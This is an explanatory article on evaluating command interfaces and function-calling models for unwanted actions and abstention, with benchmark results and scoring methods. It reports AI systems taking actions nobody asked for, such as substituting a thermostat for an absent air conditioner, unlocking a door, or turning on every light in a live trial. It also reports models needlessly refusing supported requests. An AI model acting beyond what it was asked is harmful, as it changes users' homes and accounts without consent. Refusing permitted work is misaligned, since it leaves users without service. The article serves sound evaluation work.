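# Measuring False Positives and Abstention in Natural-Language Command Interfaces

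## What a command interface does and the ways it can go wrong

A natural-language command interface is software that maps a spoken or typed request to an action from a set it can execute. Examples include a phone's voice assistant, a customer-service chat that can issue refunds, and a language model that a company has connected to its own programs. These systems can fail by acting when they should have held back or by holding back when they should have acted. Holding back is usually called *abstention*, which includes declining, saying that the request can't be done, and asking a question. Anyone who builds someone else's command model into a product (the *integrator*) needs to know how often each failure happens, which requires carefully defining what counts as each.

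### From words to action

Suppose someone says "turn on the bedroom air conditioner" in a house that runs Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation platform. Home Assistant's documentation page *Assist pipelines* lists four stages: wake word detection, speech to text, intent recognition and text to speech. A device in the room listens for its wake word, and the speech-to-text engine turns whatever follows into text. A typed request skips both steps.

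Next, the software matches the text to a function. Home Assistant keeps a fixed list of *intents*, each linking a type of request to an action, such as turning something on, setting the volume or starting a timer. Each intent has blanks to fill in, known as slots or arguments. According to Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* page, the intent for turning things on accepts combinations such as an area and a name, which here are "bedroom" and "air conditioner". The platform then executes the intent and returns a reply. According to the *Conversation API* documentation, the reply contains the targets on which the action succeeded, the targets on which it failed, and a sentence to speak aloud.

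Now suppose that the bedroom has no air conditioner. "Turn on" still matches an intent, but the slot names a missing device. Home Assistant has one error code for text that matches no intent and another for an area or device that does not exist. A system that does not distinguish these cases may act on the closest match it finds.

How likely that is depends partly on the design, and three designs matter here.

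An *intent classifier* sorts each request into one of a fixed set of labels that it learned from examples. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a test with 150 such labels, from moving money between accounts to telling a joke, plus 1,200 queries that fit none of them. A classifier gives every query one of its labels unless its builder adds a way to reject queries. Larson and colleagues tried a 151st label for everything else, a minimum probability for accepting a label, and a separate classifier that first decides whether the query is in scope. Even with 250 out-of-scope examples to train on, the best system caught 66% of the out-of-scope test queries. An intent classifier also only outputs a label, so another component has to find the air conditioner, for example, and that component can fail even when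 the label is right.

A *language model that writes function calls* receives the request, instructions and a description of what it can control, and writes the call as text. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) studied Wactorz, a deployed home system of this kind. Its prompt contains the home's entire device list and averages about 28,000 tokens (word fragments). The model replies with a list of actions in JSON, a standard data format. Each action names a type of device, an operation, the identifier of a device and any settings, such as a brightness of 50%. An empty list means that the system should do nothing. The model can handle almost any wording, but nothing in the mechanism prevents it from naming a device that is not on the list.

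*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines a *typed decision model* as one that takes an input and a set of questions, each with a finite list of options that the caller supplies with the request, and returns probabilities over exactly those options. It writes no text. In the models that *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes, the reply to a multiple-choice question contains the selected option, a probability for each option and a confidence score. *TRAIL* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) describes a home controller built on such a model. The controller asks the model which room the user means, then which device in that room, then which operation on that device, and each question also has a "none" option. At each step the controller follows the most probable option other than "none". It then multiplies the three probabilities and abstains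 if the product is below 0.27. If the model gave 0.2 to the best room, 0.5 to the best device there and 0.9 to the best operation, the product would be 0.09 and the controller would abstain. This method depends on the probabilities being reliable, which has to be tested separately.

TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first commercial model of this type, in September 2026, and its founder wrote in the announcement that it "can't" hallucinate (Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). This is true in the narrow sense that the model cannot name a device the caller did not offer, but it can still assign most of its probability to the wrong device.

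### Requests and responses

Four types of input reach a command interface. A *supported* request is one the installed system can fulfil with its actions, devices and information. An *unsupported* request is one for which no available action is right. An *underspecified* request, such as "turn off the light" in a room with two lamps, leaves out something the system needs. Some input is *not a command*, such as a remark to another person in the room. The system can respond with the right action, a wrong action, a question or a refusal, which gives sixteen combinations.

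| Request | Right action | Wrong action | Question | Refusal or silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Correct action | Wrong execution | Over-abstention (needless question) | Over-abstention (false refusal) |
| Unsupported | Cannot occur | Invented action | Correct abstention (offer of an alternative) | Correct abstention (refusal) |
| Underspecified | Lucky guess | Wrong guess | Correct abstention (clarification) | Unhelpful refusal |
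| Not a command | Cannot occur | False activation | Interruption | Correct silence |

Every entry under "Wrong action" is an *unwanted action*, meaning an executed action that the user did not ask for. An *invented action* is an unwanted action executed in response to an unsupported request.

Testers need to settle some definitions before testing starts, including what counts as a refusal. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a test for smart-home assistants, has a strict rule for requests that the home cannot fulfil. The assistant must clearly state that it has not carried out the request, give the right reason and make no false claim to have changed anything. A reply such as "I did it but ..." fails. The assistant may look up the state of a device, since that changes nothing.

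The line between supported and underspecified is harder to draw. In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) sort commands into direct ("turn on bedroom light"), indirect ("the room is too hot") and ambiguous ("I want to relax"), and they count any sensible combination of devices as a success for the ambiguous ones. For comparison, they rebuilt an older design, Sasha, on a small language model. It succeeded on only 30% of the ambiguous commands, largely because it abstains when it cannot resolve a task with confidence. A tester who thinks "I want to relax" should be answered with a question would count some of those abstentions as correct. Lim and colleagues' own system asks the user to confirm its plan for ambiguous commands, and they also present confirmation as a safeguard for sensitive operations such as unlocking a door. If the command is a plain, supported "unlock the front door", a confirmation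 would fall in the needless-question cell unless the tester exempts it, and there is a good case for exempting it for locks.

Many tests don't keep the rows and columns apart. Under the Wactorz prompt, the model should return an empty list both when no device matches and when the request is ambiguous. Masood and colleagues likewise expect the same refusal code for a missing device, an ambiguous request and an impossible value such as 150% brightness. Neither format lets the model ask a question, and a chance to ask can change what a model does. In the error analysis of *SMH-Bench* (2026), another smart-home test, models that got no interactive feedback tended to act directly on too little information.

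### Four kinds of unwanted action

Masood and colleagues put "turn on the bedroom AC" to three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of small language models. Their example home had a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony, a lock on the front door, and no air conditioner. The largest of the three models wrote `bedroom.AC.on()`. This is a *call to a function that does not exist*. It looks bad and is fairly easy to stop, since the software that executes the call can look up the name, find nothing and drop it. (The user may still hear a cheerful "done", which is a separate fault.)

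The two smaller models set the living-room thermostat, one to 24 degrees and the other to 26. This is a *substitution*, in which the model uses a real device or function in place of the missing one. No lookup will catch this error, because the thermostat exists and accepts those temperatures.

Substitution also seems to be the more common of the two, at least in the one deployed system where someone has counted both. Kasnesis and colleagues gave nine models requests for devices that the home did not have. The models produced 70 calls, 53 of which named a device that was in the home. The prompt prohibited substitution in capital letters and included a worked example of a missing television. Restricting the output to valid device names would have blocked at most the other 17 calls, and only if the models could still return an empty list.

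An *extra action* is an unrequested action performed alongside a correct one. When Masood and colleagues tried "good night, secure the front door", the largest Qwen2.5 model unlocked the door and then locked it. The door ends up locked, so a test that checks only the home's final state would pass this. Kasnesis and colleagues instead compare the whole set of actions with the expected set, so one unrequested action fails the case.

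The last kind is a *response to speech not meant for the system*. For example, a device mistakes a word in someone's phone conversation for its wake word, picks up the sentence "I told him to turn on the bedroom air conditioner", and turns the air conditioner on. Every later stage has worked properly, since the transcript is right, the air conditioner exists and the action fits the words. Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* page describes a built-in command, "Nevermind", that stops the system listening after an accidental wake word, but it only helps a user who notices in time. Measuring wake-word errors requires recordings, so they belong with the testing of spoken commands.

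### Why an action differs from a wrong answer

A wrong action by a command interface has usually taken effect by the time the user finds out, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer in a chat can doubt it, check it or ask again before relying on it.

In a live trial, Kasnesis and colleagues typed "when the livingroom door opens turn on the lights there" to a home that had no door sensor. The system, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 handling every step, switched on every light in the house. In a chat, the same misreading would have taken one more message to correct. The failure is also a little worrying because this model had never acted on an impossible request in the offline test.

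A light switched on by mistake is easy to switch off again, but other mistakes are harder to put right. Masood and colleagues mention an oven left running unattended and a front door unlocked at night. Outside the home, the user may not be able to reverse a refund or a sent message. Someone also has to notice an action before they can undo it, and nobody is watching the oven in an empty house. The interface also can't assume that users will ask only for sensible things, since people misspeak or give instructions while drunk, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *HomeBench*.

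How much worse it is to act wrongly than to wrongly do nothing depends on the action, and the integrator has to decide this for each product. The Wactorz prompt includes the rule "Acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing." This is surely right for locks and ovens, but it is too simple as a general rule, because a system that never acts would satisfy it and be useless. In the same live trial, Sonnet 5 mistook "in two minutes turn off the livingroom lights" for conversation and did nothing, which was also a failure.

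### False positives, precision and recall

For a command interface, the natural thing to count is actions. A *true positive* is an executed action that the user asked for. A *false positive* is an unwanted action, of any of the four kinds. A *false negative* is an action that the user asked for, and that the system could have taken, but did not take. Then:

- precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of executed actions that the user wanted;
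- recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of wanted, possible actions that the system carried out.

An invented test has 80 supported requests, each for one action, and 20 unsupported ones. On the supported requests, the system acts correctly 70 times, acts on the wrong device 4 times and abstains 6 times. On the unsupported requests, it acts 10 times and abstains 10 times. Each wrong-device action counts as both a false positive, because the system did something the user didn't request, and a false negative, because it didn't do what the user requested. That makes 70 true positives, 14 false positives (4 + 10) and 10 false negatives (4 + 6), so precision is 70/84, or 83%, and recall is 70/80, or 88%.

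Neither precision nor recall counts the ten correct refusals. Precision also depends on the mix of requests. If there were 200 unsupported requests instead of 20, and the system still acted on half of them, there would be 104 false positives. Precision would drop to 40% even though the system had not changed, while recall would stay the same.

Published papers do not share these definitions, and "false positive" in particular can refer to different cells of the grid. Larson and colleagues aim to detect out-of-scope queries, so a false positive for them is a supported request that the system turns away, which is over-abstention in the grid. They regard this as the milder error because the user is prompted to try again, while accepting an out-of-scope query produces a completely wrong response.

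Li and colleagues compute precision and recall over a model's outputs. The expected output for an unsupported request is an error code, so a correct refusal counts as a match, just as a correct action does. Under this scoring, the invented test has 100 outputs, 100 expected outputs and 80 matches, so precision and recall are both 80%.

Lim and colleagues count a command as a "false positive" if any extra device is on afterward, and they report the rate only for 30 direct commands. Harmony, one of the designs they compared, had a false positive rate of 37.8%, a false negative rate of 31.1% and a success rate of 41.1%. These add up to 110%, so at least a tenth of its runs contained both errors. Their own system had a false positive rate of 0.0%. They had kept only commands that were compatible with the test home's devices, so this good result doesn't show what the system would do if someone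 asked for an air conditioner that isn't there.

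## Why a single accuracy score misleads

Accuracy is the share of test requests that a system handles correctly, counting correct actions and correct refusals equally. It is easy to compute and compare, but it depends on the proportion of unsupported requests in the test. Changing that proportion can change which of two systems scores higher.

### The mix decides the winner

Suppose that system A handles 95% of supported requests correctly and acts on 60% of unsupported ones, so it correctly refuses the other 40%. System B is more cautious: it handles 80% of supported requests correctly and acts on only 5% of unsupported ones. If 10% of the requests in the test are unsupported, the scores are:

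- A: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5
- B: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 95 = 81.5

If half of the requests are unsupported, A drops to 67.5 and B rises to 87.5, though neither system has changed. A leads by 15 points on supported requests and B leads by 55 points on unsupported ones, so they tie when the unsupported share is 15 ÷ (15 + 55), or about 21%. Whoever writes the test determines which system scores higher by choosing that share, perhaps without noticing.

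Matching a benchmark's mix of requests to the mix real users produce helps, but an integrator's users may differ from the benchmark's. Even if the mix matched, accuracy would still count wrongly unlocking a door and needlessly refusing a command as equal errors.

A system with a high accuracy score can also act on many of the requests it doesn't support. If 10% of requests are unsupported, a system with 95% accuracy makes five errors per hundred requests, and anywhere from none to all five could fall among the ten unsupported ones. Its *invented-action rate*, the share of unsupported requests that led to at least one action, could therefore be anything from 0% to 50%.

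### Nine models in one home system

The same thing happens with real models. Kasnesis and colleagues ran nine of them on 116 device-control cases from a household and an office. The request was possible in 77 cases. The other 39, about a third of the test, were unsupported, and the right response was to do nothing.

Exact-match scoring fails a case if any action is missing or extra, so switching off one lamp fails if the request calls for two. For an impossible request, the expected set of actions is empty, so any action fails. For a possible request, taking a wrong action and taking no action both score zero, even though the wrong action does more harm in a house.

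Four of the smaller models show what the total can hide. (Some of these figures are worked out from the percentages that Kasnesis and colleagues published.)

| Model | Accuracy, all 116 cases | Correct on possible requests | Acted on impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1% | 76.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 56.0% | 77.9% | 87.2% |

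Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list every time, which was correct for a third of the test. Its 39 correct refusals are therefore no evidence that it recognised a missing device. Qwen3.5 4B has the opposite problem to the 2B model. It returned nothing on 72.7% of the possible requests, but when it did act on one, it was right 20 times out of 21. Accuracy ranks the 2B model first among these four, even though it would be unsafe to connect to a lock.

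The mix of possible and impossible requests also affects this comparison. Gemma4 E2B beats Qwen3.5 4B by five points on this test. If half the requests had been impossible and each model had kept its accuracy on each kind, Qwen3.5 4B would have scored 63.0% and Gemma4 E2B 45.4%. A model that never does anything would have scored 50.0%, also higher than Gemma4 E2B.

The choice of unsupported requests in a test matters, as well as their number. The test for each building included 12 requests that named a device neither building had or used a plausible name for an absent one. Qwen3.5 2B acted on all 12 in one building and on 3 of the 12 in the other. Kasnesis and colleagues warn that these groups are small, but the difference is large for one model with one prompt.

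A single score is much more informative near the top of the table. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.1%, or one error in 116 cases, so it cannot have done badly on either kind of request in this test. However, it did act on an impossible request in live use.

### Two figures instead of one

Researchers have reported the two abilities separately for years. Larson and colleagues tested their classifiers on 4,500 supported queries and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. They reported accuracy on the supported queries and recall on the out-of-scope queries, meaning the share that the classifier identified as out-of-scope.

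Two development platforms had nearly the same accuracy on supported queries but differed widely in how many out-of-scope queries they caught. With the full training set and a 151st label for out-of-scope queries, Google's DialogFlow scored 91.7% on supported queries and Rasa scored 91.5%, but DialogFlow caught only 14.0% of out-of-scope queries, while Rasa caught 45.3%. BERT, the strongest classifier on supported queries, scored 96.9% on them and caught 40.3% of out-of-scope queries. Replacing the extra label with a minimum probability for accepting a prediction lowered BERT's score on supported queries by 0.7 points and raised its out-of-scope score by 12 points.

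Tuning a system on a single score can reintroduce the problem. Larson and colleagues chose each minimum probability to give the best validation score over all the labels, treating "out of scope" as one more label. The validation set held 3,000 supported queries and 100 out-of-scope ones. Because the out-of-scope queries contributed so little to the score, the best-scoring setting may be one that rejects almost nothing. This could be why Rasa's out-of-scope recall fell to 0.0% in one condition, where some labels had fewer training examples than others.

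The same gap appears in models newer than the 2019 classifiers. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a typed decision model on two tasks built from a function-calling benchmark. When one of the offered functions was right, the model picked it in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions. Raising the number of options from 2 to 64 made almost no difference, though the added functions were on distant topics, which made this a fairly easy test. On 100 separate cases where the model had to decide whether any function applied, its accuracy was 52.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with Larson and colleagues'. The larger models that Kasnesis and colleagues tested did well on both kinds of case, so the gap is not universal.

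Training can also make a small model better at abstaining but worse at making calls. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a 500-million-parameter model that made a call in 77.8% of the cases where a function was relevant and held back in only 15.3% of the cases where none was. After training on multi-turn conversations alone, the model held back correctly 95.3% of the time, but its accuracy on simple function calls fell from 22.7% to 0.0%. Someone who saw only the 95.3% would think the retrained model was cautious and miss that it could no longer make simple calls correctly. The developers gave up on abstention for deployment, where they force the model to make a call whenever functions are supplied.

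### How the Berkeley leaderboard counts refusals

Integrators choosing a language model to write function calls will probably come across the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues, in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025), call it the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. In their early results, the top models did very well on one-shot questions but still had trouble deciding when not to act.

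The leaderboard tests this with *irrelevance* items, in which none of the offered functions fits the request. In an example from *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a model asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" called a function named `lawsuit_search`. This is the same kind of substitution as the thermostat for the air conditioner. Three models the paper compares made this kind of error on 17, 11 and 6 of the 240 items.

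The current version of the benchmark, version 4, combines five group scores. EvalScope, a software package that runs the benchmark, gives the formula in its documentation, EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*:

| Group | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|
| Agentic tasks (web search, memory) | 40% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 30% |
| Single-turn calls, user-contributed ("live") | 10% |
| Single-turn calls, curated ("non-live") | 10% |
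| Irrelevance ("hallucination") | 10% |

The weights are not proportional to the number of items. In EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the two irrelevance sets contain 1,124 of the 5,106 items, or 22%, but their weight in the overall score is less than half that. The overall score also leaves out a set of 16 "live relevance" items.

Because irrelevance items carry only 10% of the weight, a model can be bad at refusing and still rank well. The model that made 17 errors on these items invented nearly three times as many actions as the one that made 6, but this lowers its overall score by less than half a point. A model that made every possible call perfectly, and also made a call on every irrelevance item, could score up to 90, minus whatever it lost in the multi-turn tasks where a function or a parameter is missing. The weights may suit a general ranking of agents, but they are a poor fit for someone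 connecting a model to door locks, who should look up the irrelevance scores separately.

An overall score can also hide improvements. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports on an openly released family of language models. Between releases, the smaller model's overall score on the older version 3 rose only from 56.4 to 61.2, while its score on the curated irrelevance set rose from 36.3 to 69.6. The developers had added function descriptions to training conversations that needed no call, so that the model would learn not to call functions unnecessarily.

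Even an "overall" score may be based on only some of a benchmark's categories. The Apertus figure covers only single-turn categories, and its developers say it is not comparable with published entries. According to the installation guide for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard software, summary scores treat any category the tester did not run as zero. Two people can therefore report, in good faith, overall scores for the same model that are based on different tests.

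### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers use scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a flawed score can shape the systems they build. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, a student should always guess, because a guess has some chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way, giving no credit for "I don't know".

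The incentive to act is a bit weaker in command tests that include unsupported requests, because a refusal earns the point on those. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to its best action being right, a 50% chance to the user meaning some other device in the home, and a 20% chance to the request being unsupported. Acting earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0.2, so the grading favours acting even though the action would be wrong 70% of the time. If the test has no unsupported requests, abstaining never earns anything.

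The classic remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*, then an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the system should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues would also state the penalty or the confidence target in the question itself, so that the model can use it in choosing whether to answer.

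*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, tested whether grading could affect a developer's choices. It applied a simple safeguard to four leading models of late 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions with no stated penalty for errors, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42. With a penalty of 1 for each error applied to the same answers, the safeguard raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions did state the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tried, including zero.

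This is good evidence that accuracy can discourage a useful safeguard, but it comes from factual questions. I expect the same incentive with commands, since the arithmetic is the same, but stating the stakes may help less there. The Wactorz prompt already includes a warning that acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing, and Gemma4 E2B still acted on 87.2% of the impossible requests. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that leaves it out is closer to normal use.

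An integrator buying a finished product may do better to penalize wrong answers without telling the product. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for products that answer questions from a collection of documents. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so a product should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. The products aren't told this rule, so the test measures how readily each one abstains as shipped.

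### Can one number still be used for ranking?

The usual defence of a single score is that people have to choose between systems. Ravikumar (2026) argues in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that reporting three numbers does not produce a ranking, "and practitioners rank". He proposes ranking systems by expected utility, which means assigning a value to each right answer, wrong answer and abstention, then adding up the values. Because people disagree about those values, he would publish the ranking at a range of error penalties so that readers can use the one that fits their own view.

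Penalizing wrong answers can change how models rank. Ravikumar re-scored published results for eight older models on factual questions. GPT-4o was second on accuracy, with 38.2% right, but it abstained on only 1% of the questions and got the rest wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. A hypothetical system that never answers would score zero, higher than all eight.

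So a useful check on any composite score is to apply it to systems nobody would want. The table below scores systems A and B, a system that never acts, and one that always acts and is perfect on supported requests. In the penalty rows, a right action earns 1 point, an unwanted action loses 3 or 9, and an abstention earns nothing. Those rows are calculated as if A and B abstain on the supported requests they fail. All scores are out of 100.

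| Score | Always acts | Never acts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10% unsupported | 90.0 | 10.0 | 89.5 | 81.5 |
| Accuracy, 50% unsupported | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 87.5 |
| Penalty of 3, 10% unsupported | 60.0 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| Penalty of 9, 10% unsupported | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 67.5 |
| Product of the two success rates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| Lower of the two success rates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

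Accuracy works badly when 10% of requests are unsupported, because the system that always acts gets the highest score. In the 50% row, accuracy equals the average of the two success rates (right actions on supported requests and right refusals on unsupported ones). Both useless systems score 50 there, which is tolerable as long as readers know that 50 is the floor and not a middling result.

Penalty scores do better, and they are meaningful because the penalty represents how bad an unwanted action is. However, they still depend on the mix of supported and unsupported requests, and the penalty has to be high enough. With a penalty of 1 and 10% unsupported requests, the system that always acts would score 80.0 and beat both A and B. A high enough penalty will put the never-acting system first. I don't think this is a defect, because if every candidate scores below zero at the penalty the integrator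 considers right, the sensible choice is to keep using the wall switch.

A score of zero can be ambiguous. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model that answers everything and is right half the time gets 0, and so does a model that never answers.

The product of the two rates and the lower of the two both score the useless systems zero, whatever the mix of requests. So does paired accuracy, which gives credit only when a system correctly handles both a supported request and its unsupported twin. Any of these is a reasonable choice if an integrator needs one number to shorten a long list of candidates, but it can't replace the two rates behind it. Qwen3.5 2B and 4B both have a product of 26%, yet one acted on two thirds of the unsupported requests and the other did nothing on nearly three quarters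 of the supported ones.

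## Building the sample of test commands

An invented-action rate depends on which unsupported requests the test includes, so a tester who picks easy ones will get a misleadingly low rate. Building a fair sample takes six steps: listing what the installed system can do, collecting real requests, writing unsupported requests of each kind, varying the wording, settling the answer key, and holding back part of the sample.

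### List what the system can do

"Dim the hall light" is a supported command only if the hall has a light that dims. The tester therefore needs a list of every device or function, any other names people use for it, the operations it accepts and the range of each setting. This list can get long. HomeBench, the test by Li and colleagues, contains 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each, and Masood and colleagues put the number of available actions at about 140 per home.

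The tester should also save the state of the home, because that state can determine whether a request is possible. For example, "Turn the light up by 20%" is possible when the light is at 60% but not when it is at 90%. *SimuHome*, by Seo, Yang and colleagues, presents a simulator in which running a device changes the temperature and humidity over time, which earlier smart-home tests ignored. In a simpler set-up, restoring the saved state before each command is enough.

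### Collect real requests

Logs from a live system show what people ask for and how they phrase it. For *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that users sent to three customer-service chatbots over 15 days. The chatbots did not support 42% of these messages at a mattress shop, 54% at a seller of fitness supplements and 72% at an online gaming company. These figures are somewhat inflated because the labellers counted any message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope. They still vary too much for an integrator to rely on a figure from another product.

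Real messages were also harder to classify. With almost no filtering of uncertain answers, the best of five systems got 67% to 84% of the supported messages right, depending on the chatbot. Similar systems score above 90% on CLINC150, the 150-intent test by Larson and colleagues, whose queries come from paid crowd workers. Part of that gap is probably due to training data, because the chatbots had only 328 to 600 examples each, compared with 15,000 for CLINC150.

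Logs underrepresent requests that have failed before, because users stop making them, and a new product has no logs. In either case, the tester can ask people what they would say to an assistant about a topic, as Larson and colleagues did, ideally without showing them the list of functions.

### Write unsupported requests of each kind

Logs rarely contain enough examples of every kind of request that should not lead to an action, so the tester has to write some. The table lists eight kinds.

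| Kind | Type of request | In a home | On a phone or in customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent device | Unsupported | "Turn on the bedroom air conditioner" (there is none) | "Print my boarding pass" (no printer) |
| Absent capability | Unsupported | "Dim the hall light" (it only switches on and off) | "Refund my last order" (the system can only look orders up) |
| Value out of range | Unsupported | "Set the thermostat to 60 degrees" (the maximum is 30) | "Set an alarm for 25:00" |
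| Near-miss name | Unsupported | "Turn on the bedside lamp" (there is only a ceiling light) | "Text Marina" (the only similar contact is Marianne) |
| Unrelated topic | Unsupported | "Who won the match last night?" | "What's a good name for a cat?" |
| Missing detail | Underspecified | "Change the thermostat" | "Set an alarm" |
| Ambiguous target | Underspecified | "Turn off the light" (there are two) | "Call Sam" (there are two Sams) |
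| Ordinary talk | Not a command | "I told him to turn on the air conditioner" | "It's been a long week" |

Some of these boundaries are blurry. If everyone in the house calls the ceiling light "the bedside lamp", a request that uses that name is supported. "It's too bright in here" is a command if someone says it to the assistant and ordinary talk if they say it to their partner, and the text alone doesn't show which.

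Each request needs checking against the inventory after someone has written it. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for queries outside their 150 intents, only about 69% of the queries they received were out of scope.

HomeBench avoids much of this work by generating requests from rules. Li and colleagues listed every possible command in each simulated home, reversed the rules to find devices and operations that the home lacked, and had GPT-3.5 turn both lists into sentences. The test set has 6,187 valid and 6,765 invalid single-device requests. Another 4,072 requests mix valid and invalid parts, and a few hundred ask for several things that are all valid or all invalid.

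HomeBench tested 13 language models, which are now old. Given four worked examples, Gemma2-27B succeeded on 79% of the valid single requests and 11% of the invalid ones. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on 84% and 88%, but got only 38% of the mixed requests completely right, the highest share of any model. HomeBench is a good source of requests for absent devices and capabilities, but it has no category for ordinary talk, near-miss names or ambiguous targets.

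### Why near requests are harder to reject

Requests close to a supported function are harder to reject than requests on unrelated topics, but a test set can easily consist mostly of unrelated ones. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) looked at 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and found four about banking and none about credit cards. A bank that used those queries would learn little about how its assistant handles requests for banking services it doesn't offer.

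Zhang and colleagues used unsupported requests that were more like the supported ones. They trained classifiers on ten of CLINC150's 15 banking intents and held out the other five, which they chose because they resembled some of the ten. For example, asking for the balance of a bill was supported, but asking when the bill was due was not. They trained the classifiers on five examples of each supported intent, and the classifiers rejected a request if no intent's probability reached a threshold.

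RoBERTa, generally the strongest of the five classifiers, caught 97.0% of the unrelated queries and 78.4% of the near ones, with 83.8% accuracy on supported requests in both tests. With credit-card intents, it caught 96.7% of the unrelated queries and 86.8% of the near ones. This gap is smaller partly because RoBERTa rejected more supported requests in the near test. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each test, and RoBERTa's accuracy on supported requests fell from 81.2% in the unrelated test to 64.5% in the near one.

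Unrelated queries got lower confidence scores than supported ones, but the scores of near requests overlapped with those of supported ones, so no threshold could separate them cleanly. To test whether shared words such as "bill" were responsible, Zhang and colleagues hid the five words that the most easily confused intents had most in common. RoBERTa still confused most of them. It assigned one query, reduced to "i … to … what day i … to … my water …", to the bill-balance intent with a confidence of 0.84.

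Those classifiers are from 2021 and had very little training data, but newer systems show the same pattern. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) gave models a menu of five CLINC150 intents plus "none". Jev chose "none" 63.7% of the time when the menu held five similar intents but not the right one, and 77.0% when the query fell outside all 150 intents. The figures for the language model Qwen2.5-7B were 45.0% and 67.0%. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which tries to detect out-of-scope requests from a language model's internal activity, also found near ones substantially harder to catch.

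Function-calling models can also fail on near requests because they tend to call a function when the details of a request fit its parameters one for one. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) describes a user who asks for a refund when the model has only a function for transferring money. The refund request supplies an amount and a recipient, which are the details a transfer needs. A tester can write hard cases by picking a supported function, keeping its parameters and changing the purpose of the request.

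Unrelated requests still belong in the test because models still accept some of them. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, given no training examples, caught 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1%. Haiku still missed about one in seven. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that leading models, when offered only irrelevant functions, called one 19.8% of the time on average.

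### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is the same request made in two homes that differ in one respect, such as whether the bedroom has an air conditioner. Since the words are identical, the right response depends entirely on the home.

Separate lists of supported and unsupported requests can't guarantee this. If the unsupported list mentions aquarium heaters and pool covers while the supported list mentions lights and thermostats, a model could score well on both by refusing requests with unusual nouns, without checking which devices the home has. It would then refuse to switch on the aquarium heater in a home that has one. The requests in the two lists may also differ in length or politeness, especially if different people wrote them. A pair rules out all of these shortcuts. It also exposes fixed habits such as always refusing, which gets exactly half of each pair right.

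Kasnesis and colleagues put seven such requests to both of their buildings. For each request, only one building had the device. Qwen3.5 0.8B never acted, so it was right in 7 of the 14 cases but never in both cases of a pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 got both cases right in all seven pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in six. Gemma4 E2B was right in only 5 cases, fewer than if it had never acted. Seven pairs are too few to rank good models, but they are enough to identify one as weak as Gemma4 E2B.

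Masood and colleagues made about 200 pairs of test cases by editing simulated homes. They removed the device the user named, added a missing one, deleted an operation, narrowed a range to just exclude the requested value, or added a second device of the same type to make the request ambiguous. Their system, Trail, was right on 85.1% of these requests, and a fine-tuned language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 79.9%. Those figures score each half of a pair separately. The fine-tuned model could have got both halves right in about 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on how many of its errors fell in the same pair.

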